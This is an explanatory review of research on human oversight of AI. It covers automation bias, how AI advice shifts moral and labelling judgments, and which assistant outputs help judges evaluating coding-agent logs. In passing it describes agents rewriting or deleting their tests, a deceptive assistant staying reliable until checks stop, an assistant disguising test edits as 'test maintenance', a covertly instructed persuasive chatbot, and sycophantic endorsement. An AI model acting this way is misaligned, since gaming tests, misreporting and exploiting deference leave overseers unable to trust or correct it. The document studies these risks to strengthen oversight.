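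Verdicts of "unacceptable" are usually easier to verify than verdicts of "acceptable", because a single step in the log can prove a violation, while ruling out violations requires checking the whole log. If the assistant wrongly accuses the agent of deleting a test, the judge can look at the cited step and see that this didn't happen. If the assistant wrongly clears the agent, every reason it gives may be true while the violation is somewhere else in the log. Explanations are therefore likely to prevent false rejections more easily than false acceptances, which are the more dangerous error.

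Developers can narrow this gap by dividing "acceptable" into claims that a complete check can settle. Comparing all the test files before and after the agent's work would reveal any lasting change, wherever in the log it happened. Software separate from the assistant should make the comparison, so that the judge doesn't have to trust the assistant's report of the result.

An agent's intentions are harder to check, and they matter because the standard of acceptability excuses honest mistakes but not deception. An assistant can write a plausible account of why the agent changed a test, but the judge can't verify it directly, just as people given a justification for moral advice may have no agreed fact to check it against. Developers could rely less on such accounts by basing the standard on conduct, for example by requiring agents to mention every change to a test in their final report. An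 agent that makes an honest mistake can still follow this rule, and a judge can compare the report with the changed files without deciding what the agent meant.

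## Why do judges defer when nothing is trying to persuade them?

A rationale that takes a minute to check is useful only if the judge checks it. People often skip checking even when the assistant states a verdict without arguing for it. This tendency is called automation bias, and psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits.

### Errors of commission and omission

By the 1990s, computers were taking over navigation and fault detection in airliners, and similar systems were spreading to nuclear power plants and hospitals. Designers hoped these systems would reduce human error, but *Automation Bias* (1998), a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described a new source of it, people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

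The resulting errors come in two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a judge might accept an assistant's claim that the coding agent did not change its tests, when the log shows that it did. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. If the assistant flags only three of four suspicious steps, for example, the judge may overlook the fourth.

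In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people with and without an automated aid on a simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, describes 80 students who followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button when certain events appeared on the map or gauges. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events, staying silent on six and giving a wrong instruction on the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

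| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score, but people who had it did far worse when it failed. They missed 41 per cent of the events it did not flag, while people without it missed 3 per cent. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

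A 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explains both kinds of error through attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling. Some never look at a gauge, and others look at it without taking in what it shows. If this is right, a judge could open the log at the correct line and still miss the problem, so a record of the judge opening it would not prove that the judge had checked it.

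### When is a check worth the judge's time?

Deference can also be a sensible decision about how to spend time. A check pays for itself when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose the assistant is wrong in one of every 50 cases, and a five-minute check catches half of its errors. A rater who misses an error loses the equivalent of 60 minutes of work, perhaps through a lower bonus. On average, a check saves the rater 1/50 × 1/2 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. That is less than the five minutes it takes, so the rater skips it.

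The developer faces a different loss. With the same assistant and the same check, checking is worthwhile once a missed error would waste more than 500 minutes of work, a little over eight hours. A false acceptance that teaches a model to rewrite its tests could easily waste more than that. The developer would then want the rater to check every case, even though the rater has good reason to check none.

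A better assistant widens this gap. If it errs once in 500 cases, the rater's expected saving falls to less than four seconds. A rater who checked every case would work about 83 hours, on average, to find one error.

The total number of errors may still fall. In 1,000 cases, the first assistant makes 20 errors, and ten get through if the judge checks everything. The second makes two, and both get through if the judge checks nothing. A developer who cared only about the total would choose the second assistant. But without checking, the human verdict would copy the assistant's, including its blind spots. A deceptive assistant could also exploit this by being reliable until people stopped checking.

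Some evidence supports the idea that people defer to avoid the effort of checking. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify, and the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when checking was easy. But the time a check takes is not the only obstacle. The students in the flight simulator only had to glance at a gauge, and most of the time they still obeyed the wrong instruction. Making checks easier should help, but a judge with other things to do may skip even easy ones.

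### Pathologists, doctors and teachers

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they saw the same images again with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

With the AI, the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but introduced 38.

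Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent (38 of 560 cases). The rate of overreliance must be higher, because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made two weeks apart.

There were 19 of these harmful changes with the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates involved were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. Experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they were short of time. A safety team that paid its judges by the case would create similar pressure.

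*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of each group consulted the model.

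Doctors given the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given the flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would average about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice at all. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

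Grading is closer to judging acceptability, because teachers apply a standard to someone else's work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposed grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the proposed grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

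| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. It made no significant difference for lenient grades. The extra deference to AI is therefore small. Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when the grade was attributed to a colleague, which suggests that a proposed verdict influences judges regardless of who proposes it.

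A harsh grade corresponds to a verdict of "unacceptable", so the AI label seems to have encouraged the equivalent of false rejections, which are usually less dangerous than false acceptances. That is mildly reassuring about false acceptances, but it gives little reason for confidence because each teacher graded only one exercise, and teachers left the lenient grades further from the fair mark, in absolute terms, than the harsh ones.

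### Approving a coding agent's requests

Many people at work already judge whether an AI's behaviour is acceptable, because coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. If people defer when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth, we would expect users to approve most of these requests quickly, because nearly all are harmless, a long command takes effort to read, and the user is usually in the middle of something else.

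A high approval rate does not prove overreliance, however. Suppose 97 of every 100 requests are harmless. A user who judges every request correctly approves 97 per cent, and a user who approves everything approves 100 per cent. The rates differ by only three percentage points, but the first user stops every harmful request and the second stops none. Developers need to know how often people approve harmful requests, and they can find out by planting some in a test environment where they can do no damage.

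The same arithmetic is a reason to ask the user less often. If fixed rules could safely approve 90 of the 97 harmless requests, the user would see only ten, three of them harmful. The chance that a request shown to the user is harmful would rise from 3 to 30 per cent, making a careful look ten times as valuable. This depends on the rules being right, because nobody would look at the other 90.

### Do experts defer less?

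Expertise seems to help in some tasks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
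|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but in those cases they still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists with longer careers relied less on the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) simulated breast imaging decisions and found that a higher level of training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), though the study was small and used written descriptions instead of images.

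Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology, and little or none on the others. Years of teaching made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap. Still, a safety team should not assume that people who use AI every day will be the most sceptical judges.

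Other research finds that people rely on AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), professional radiologists who were given an AI's predictions did no better on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. Medical Economics (2026) reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, a tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts.

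These results are compatible with automation bias. Someone can ignore a lot of good advice and still accept some bad advice, as the pathologists did. Distrusting all advice more would reduce the second error but increase the first. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists mistakenly treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent. A judge could make the same mistake after reading a log and then the assistant's summary of it. If the agent wrote a misleading note in the log, it may have misled both the judge and the assistant, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems.

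### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell judges that the assistant makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 616 people. Participants sorted invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light, which was easy to see. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. This is the kind of consistent error that would matter in training.

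| Experiment | Errors on the blind spot, no warning | With a warning | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told that 20% of recommendations were wrong | 29% | 13% | |
| 2: told that AI can be biased and make errors | 30% | 17% | |
| 3: same warning as in experiment 2 | 35% | 32% | 4% |

In the first experiment, a third group learned that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct, which is the same fact in different words. Their error rate was 20 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either other group's. The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned people made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI.

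Ignorance of the AI's failings does not explain why judges defer. In the first experiment, people who received no warning followed many of the AI's mistakes even though they knew it sometimes made them. They guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 17 per cent.

The errors also continued after the AI was removed. When the researchers switched it off in the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still misjudged 24 per cent of these samples, compared with 6 per cent for people who had never used it. Those who had been warned misjudged 15 per cent, which was not significantly different from either group. An occasional session without the assistant might therefore not restore a judge's independence, and could be a misleading measure of how the judge would have performed had they never used it.

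An honest warning is also of limited use when errors are rare, because telling judges that an assistant errs once in 500 cases gives them a good reason not to check. The EU's AI Act nevertheless relies partly on awareness. Vicente and Matute note that it requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI.

### Training and accountability

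Training works better when it explains the specific errors. In a second experiment in the NASA report, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator alone or in pairs, with the same kind of imperfect aid. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also learned what errors of commission and omission are and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the first group obeyed an average of 3.8, the second 3.3 and the third 2.6. Only the third group's improvement was statistically significant. None of the training reduced errors of omission.

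Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. The second member shared responsibility for monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to solve. A safety team that gives two busy judges the same assistant should not count on one of them to catch what the other misses.

Twenty hours of general training did not remove the problem for the doctors in Pakistan. Both groups in the trial had the training, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers on the grading study, makes a similar point in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." Her team is developing a course to show teachers how and when their own judgment is likely to fail.

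Accountability should work by making a missed error have worse consequences for the judge. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots feel accountable and found no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. The effect seems to depend on what people have to answer for and whether they take it seriously.

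Badly designed accountability could make deference worse. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgment to avoid blame for contradicting it. If a developer investigates judges' decisions only when they overrule the assistant, their safest course is always to agree. This is another reason for audits to include a random sample of agreements.

A developer could also make checking worth a judge's time by planting wrong verdicts among the assistant's real ones and paying a bonus for each one caught. Suppose one case in ten contains a planted error, a check finds half of them, and the bonus is two hours' pay. A check then earns the judge an average of six minutes' pay for five minutes' work, however rarely the assistant errs on its own. The planted errors have to look like real ones, or judges will learn to recognize them. They also have to cover the assistant's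 blind spots, which is difficult when the developer doesn't know what those are.

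## Are judgments of right and wrong as easy to shift as judgments of fact?

Suppose the coding agent's tests really were out of date. The agent changed two expected answers without asking first, but mentioned the change in its final report. Two careful judges could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether an agent may change tests without permission.

Whether an action is acceptable is partly a judgment of value. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay on the human side of AI training, points out that asking people whether an action is "better or worse" mixes questions of fact and value. According to the essay, some disagreements are likely to persist even among people with unlimited knowledge and time to think. *Alignment is social*, the abstract of a talk at the machine learning conference ICML, says that societies settle which behaviours are acceptable through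 formal and informal institutions. Where they have not settled a case, there may be no correct answer to check a judgment against.

Researchers need to know which verdicts are wrong to count cases of overreliance. Even without knowing this, they can randomise the AI's recommendation and measure how far people's verdicts follow it.

### Advice on the footbridge

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) did this with the footbridge dilemma in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Utilitarians, who seek the greatest good for the greatest number, would tend to push. Followers of Kant object to using a person merely as a means. Most people think pushing is wrong.

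In an online study in May 2023, people read a question about whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, read an answer, and then gave their own judgment. ChatGPT had written the answers in December 2022, when it sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers randomly varied the direction of the advice, whether it came with an argument, and whether they attributed it to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. They analysed the responses of the 1,269 people who correctly recalled who had advised them and what the advice was.

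| Source of the advice | Approved when advised to push | Approved when advised not to | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without one | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without one | 78% | 19% | 59 |

These effects are large. The equivalent gap for Claude in Liu and colleagues' quiz was 27 points, although the quiz takers knew that their partner might mislead them. Krügel and colleagues also chose the footbridge dilemma because they had previously found advice surprisingly influential there, so other moral questions may produce smaller gaps.

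Nobody in the experiment judged without advice, so it can't show which recommendation moved people more. In a study in Japan, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), 27 per cent of 130 people approved of pushing before they saw anything from an AI. That is close to the figures for Krügel and colleagues' participants who were advised not to push, which suggests that the advice mostly moved people towards approving an act that people usually reject, the equivalent of a false acceptance in a safety test.

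Neither the argument nor the source made a statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma, and that they justify following it afterwards. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it was ChatGPT's rated its plausibility at 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who thought it came from a moral advisor rated the same advice at 3.79, although they credited their advisor with more moral authority. On this view, people who couldn't use the chatbot's authority to justify their choice relied on the quality of its advice instead.

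The finding that arguments added nothing detectable is well supported, because the study was large and the researchers registered their plan in advance. The explanation is less certain. The ratings come only from people who followed the advice, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. People may also have expected little from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised. The study used only one dilemma, so the researchers couldn't test whether advice has less influence when the choice is easy.

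Tamura and colleagues found some evidence that difficulty matters. When people were shown arguments from ChatGPT against their own verdicts, 37 per cent reversed their verdict on the footbridge case, and 32 per cent did so on a version in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch. In both cases, people who had found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it, while general trust in AI made no significant difference. However, the study had no control group that answered twice without seeing an argument, so some people may have changed their verdicts anyway.

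### When reasons did matter

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that an AI had more influence when it gave reasons. They divided 165 people in Russia into four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas, mostly about sacrificing one person to save five. One group answered alone. Another heard an AI give its answer first, and a third heard the AI add a sentence or two of moral reasoning. The fourth joined a video call in which the other participants were secretly working for the researchers. The AI was also staged; a hidden operator played recordings in a robotic voice. The scripted answers went against common moral norms on 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

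People rated each action from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 5 ("absolutely necessary"). The conformity index is the average distance between a person's ratings and a set of "predicted" ratings, so a lower number is meant to show more conformity. The index averaged 1.56 in the group whose AI gave no reasons, 1.23 in the group whose AI gave reasons and 1.12 in the human group. The two AI groups differed significantly from each other, but the group whose AI gave reasons did not differ significantly from the human group.

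The description of this index is confusing. Venerina and colleagues write that the predicted ratings came from the people who answered alone, but also that they scripted the AI's answers to oppose that group's answers. If the index measured distance from the unaided answers, a lower number would mean less influence, and the finding would be reversed. Their interpretation works only if the predicted ratings were the AI's scripted answers. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the script favoured or opposed sacrificing one person. Even if their interpretation is right, there is no index value for people who heard no advice, so the index can't show how far the AI moved people when it gave no reasons.

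Venerina and colleagues also compared what people said aloud with what they wrote privately. The two differed in 56 per cent of answers in the human group but only 2.6 per cent in the group that heard the AI's reasons. The researchers infer that the AI changed people's minds, while the human majority mostly won outward agreement. But people the AI had not influenced would also have written what they had just said, and mismatches were rarest (0.8 per cent) among people who heard no reasons.

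| | Krügel and colleagues | Venerina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas per person | 1 | 18 |
| Form of the advice | Written | Spoken, before the person answered aloud |
| People | 1,269 in eight groups | 165 in four groups |
| Direction of the advice | Randomly for or against | Against common norms in 12 dilemmas |
| Effect of adding reasons | None detected | More conformity |

Repetition might explain the different results. In interviews, some people who had heard the AI's answers without reasons called it a soulless machine or assumed it was not fully trained. After several strange answers, a listener may decide the system is faulty, whereas reasons could make the same answers seem considered. Participants in the footbridge study saw only one piece of advice, so they had no pattern to notice. A judge who works through many cases with the same assistant is more like Venerina and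 colleagues' listeners, but the footbridge study provides much stronger evidence. Removing an assistant's reasons doesn't reliably reduce its influence on moral verdicts, even though giving reasons may increase it.

### Everyday wrongs and real money

Most decisions a coding agent makes are less agonising than trolley dilemmas, which offer only bad options. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary cases, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three people rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale, then discussed it with a chatbot. In half of the cases, the chatbot had secret instructions to push people toward a more lenient rating if theirs was high and a stricter one if it was low.

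When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 among the 26 people whose ratings were low enough to include. People rated this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out drift as the explanation. The shift towards leniency was small, and on average people still considered the acts clearly wrong, so a judge who moved this far would change only borderline verdicts.

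Decisions that cost people money may be harder to shift. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People who discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 for those who received no advice. These differences could be due to chance, although people found ChatGPT's advice much more convincing than human advice.

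An assistant with a fixed view might still have an effect. The researchers had not told ChatGPT to favour either side, and it endorsed the person's own plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70. A safety team that tested an assistant's moral standard in isolation might therefore learn little about what it would tell a judge who already had an opinion. Judges also have none of their own money at stake in a verdict, so in that respect their position is closer to the hypothetical dilemmas.

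### Labels that drift towards the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied judgments that are subjective but not moral. They had 410 online workers make more than 7,000 annotations of quotations from community discussions in New York and Boston. The workers decided which themes each quotation expressed, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by an AI model, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each quotation.

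| New York quotations | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions saved no time, though people who saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra seconds they took. The suggestions made people more confident in their answers. People failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they had probably not stopped reading. They seem to have accepted reasonable-looking labels that they would not have chosen themselves.

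Without help, majorities of labelers found only four quotations in which someone based a decision about vaccination on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, majorities found 19. GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong about the other 15, because it may have applied the label more broadly. But a researcher using the assisted labels would have reached a different conclusion about the community.

Evaluation becomes circular when a developer uses such labels to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds labels that people did not choose or misses ones that they did. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The score of Llama, an open model, rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its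 suggestions instead.

Agreement between people also becomes less informative, since they may agree only because they all saw the same suggestion.

Training on assisted verdicts could change the standard itself. Suppose that judges working alone accept 20 per cent of the test edits that agents make without permission. The assistant recommends accepting 60 per cent, and judges who see its recommendations accept 40 per cent, halfway between the two. If the developer trains a new assistant on those verdicts, it will recommend accepting 40 per cent. Judges who kept their original standard would then bring the rate down to 30 per cent, then 25, and the bias would gradually disappear. But if the judges had come to see 40 per cent as normal, they would agree with the assistant and the rate would stay there, even though nobody had chosen that standard.

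Developers can detect this by reserving some cases for judges who have never worked with the assistant and scoring it only against their verdicts. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts might be less easily influenced than crowd workers. The study's task was also deliberately ambiguous, so the effect should be weaker where a written standard leaves less to interpretation.

### When should an argument change a verdict?

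A judge ought to change their mind when given a good argument. If the assistant points out that other programmers rely on the tests the agent edited, and the judge becomes stricter, the judge may have learned something relevant. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines rational persuasion by an AI as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant, but forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

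Checking the assistant's words against such a list is not enough, because an argument can be sound without being what changed the judge's mind. In the footbridge dilemma, people followed the advice about as often when the researchers had removed the argument. A developer could test for this by giving some judges only the recommendation. If their verdicts shift as much as those of judges who also see the argument, the argument is probably not responsible.

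Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes judging manipulation by its effect instead of by the AI's intent. On this account, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney uses each person's own considered view as the standard, rather than what is objectively good, because an objective standard would let developers or regulators impose their values and could permit an AI to exaggerate the benefits of exercise for people's own good. Researchers can also put people in roughly semi-ideal conditions and see what they choose, without working out what the AI intended.

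One practical test is to have the judge read the best case against the agent's edit after the assistant has argued that it was acceptable, and then decide again. The most recent argument may have an advantage, so researchers should give two groups the same arguments in opposite orders. Suppose 77 per cent of one group and 23 per cent of the other approve after reading one side. If both end up near 40 per cent after reading both sides, the order no longer matters, but a wide gap would mean the verdict still depends on which argument came first. Neither Krügel and colleagues nor Venerina and colleagues ran such a test.

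People may abandon a newly adopted view after hearing the other side even if no one manipulated them into it. After reading one set of counterarguments, about a third of the people in Tamura and colleagues' study abandoned verdicts they had reached on their own. A fair test of manipulation would therefore compare how often people abandon assisted and unaided verdicts after reading the same counterarguments.

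Another option is to tell judges how the assistant influenced them and ask whether they still stand by the verdict. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) draws on the idea that people feel played when they learn they have been manipulated. A judge who discovered that a coin toss had determined the assistant's recommendation might well reconsider. But if people find reasons for a choice after making it, as Krügel and colleagues suggest, they may sincerely endorse a verdict that the coin toss produced. Judges' behavior after hearing the other side is better evidence of whether they were influenced than their assurance that they were not.

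Two judges could pass all these tests and still disagree, because the tests only check whether a verdict reflects the judge's own values. Developers need a common standard for training, so they should settle recurring questions of value before the judging starts. For example, a panel working without the assistant could decide whether agents may edit tests without permission, and write down the rule. Judges would then mostly have to decide whether an agent broke the rule, which they can check in the log. For questions that depend on disagreements between people, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that an AI system could fall back on further human deliberation. Judges could likewise send cases that the rules don't cover to the panel instead of following the assistant's recommendation.

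## Which parts of the assistant's output should the judge see?

Once a panel has written down when agents may edit tests, the judge still has to find out what the agent did. An assistant that has read the log could show the judge the lines it selected, its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or a combination of these. In fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues compared such combinations and examined which cases need a person.

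The judges had to say whether a sentence that Google's AI model Gemini had written was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and the majority opinion of three trained fact-checkers served as the right answer. The judges were crowd workers, who could search the web. Their assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, which the team had trained to work in five steps:

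1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain what the evidence shows about each claim.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is "accurate" only if every claim is.

### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

The AI was right about 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and individual crowd workers about 75.1 per cent. Taking the majority answer of the people who rated each sentence raised the human figure to 80.6 per cent, still well below the AI's. Confidence routing therefore uses people only where the AI is unsure:

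1. Run the AI 50 times on the same sentence and discard badly formatted outputs, which leaves about 33.
2. Treat the most common verdict as the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs that agree with it as the AI's confidence.
3. If the confidence is above 62 per cent, accept the AI's verdict.
4. Otherwise, use the majority verdict of the human judges.

The fourth step applied to 280 sentences. People were right on 71.3 per cent of these and the AI on 60.5 per cent, so the combined system reached 89.3 per cent accuracy on the full set.

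People did better than the AI on these sentences because the system picked those where the AI's confidence was low, which are hard for this particular AI. They were harder than average for people too, but people's accuracy was only nine points below their overall figure, while the AI's was 27 points below its own. Routing only works if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people make many of their mistakes on different cases. The team also chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which it measured the gain, which may overstate the gain, although routing also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74 per cent.

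Sending only the doubtful cases to a person does not catch confident errors. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, 111 in the 280 doubtful sentences and 125 in the other 1,638, so more than half of its mistakes never reached a person. If an assistant always described rewritten tests as "test maintenance", its outputs would agree with each other, so nobody would check those cases.

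### Ten versions of the help

In the next experiment, the team divided new sessions among ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, one saw only search results, and one saw search results with the selected quotations (evidence-only assistance). Six groups saw different combinations involving the AI's reasoning, verdicts or confidence, and the last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All the help came with warnings that it could be misleading.

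These are the results for individual judges on the 280 doubtful sentences:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
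| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45 per cent figure can be worked out from the others in its row. It means reasoning and verdicts together led people to misjudge at least a quarter of the sentences they would have got right alone. Adding the AI's confidence didn't help. People were then right 84 per cent of the time when the AI was right, and still did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

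A verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused overreliance. A verdict alone had no statistically significant effect, but this is poor evidence that bare verdicts are safe, because the estimated harm from one of the versions without a significant effect was almost as large as the harm from the verdict with confidence.

Evidence-only assistance was the only version that helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find good evidence and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues sorted cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so some of the "wrong" cases probably came with useful quotations. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar failing in AI judges that listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When they gave a one-sided verdict on a claim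 with conflicting evidence, their own lists usually included evidence against that verdict, which a person who sees only the list can still weigh properly.

People did better overall with evidence-only assistance than with no help (*p* = 0.023), but this result is only modestly convincing by itself because the team compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. Si and colleagues found a similar pattern with source passages, which makes the result more credible.

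Paying for accuracy did not prevent overreliance. The team offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent of their answers right. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate than unaided people. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze tasks, but participants there could check a highlighted route quickly. Fact-checking is slower, and every kind of help in the DeepMind experiment increased the time people spent on each sentence.

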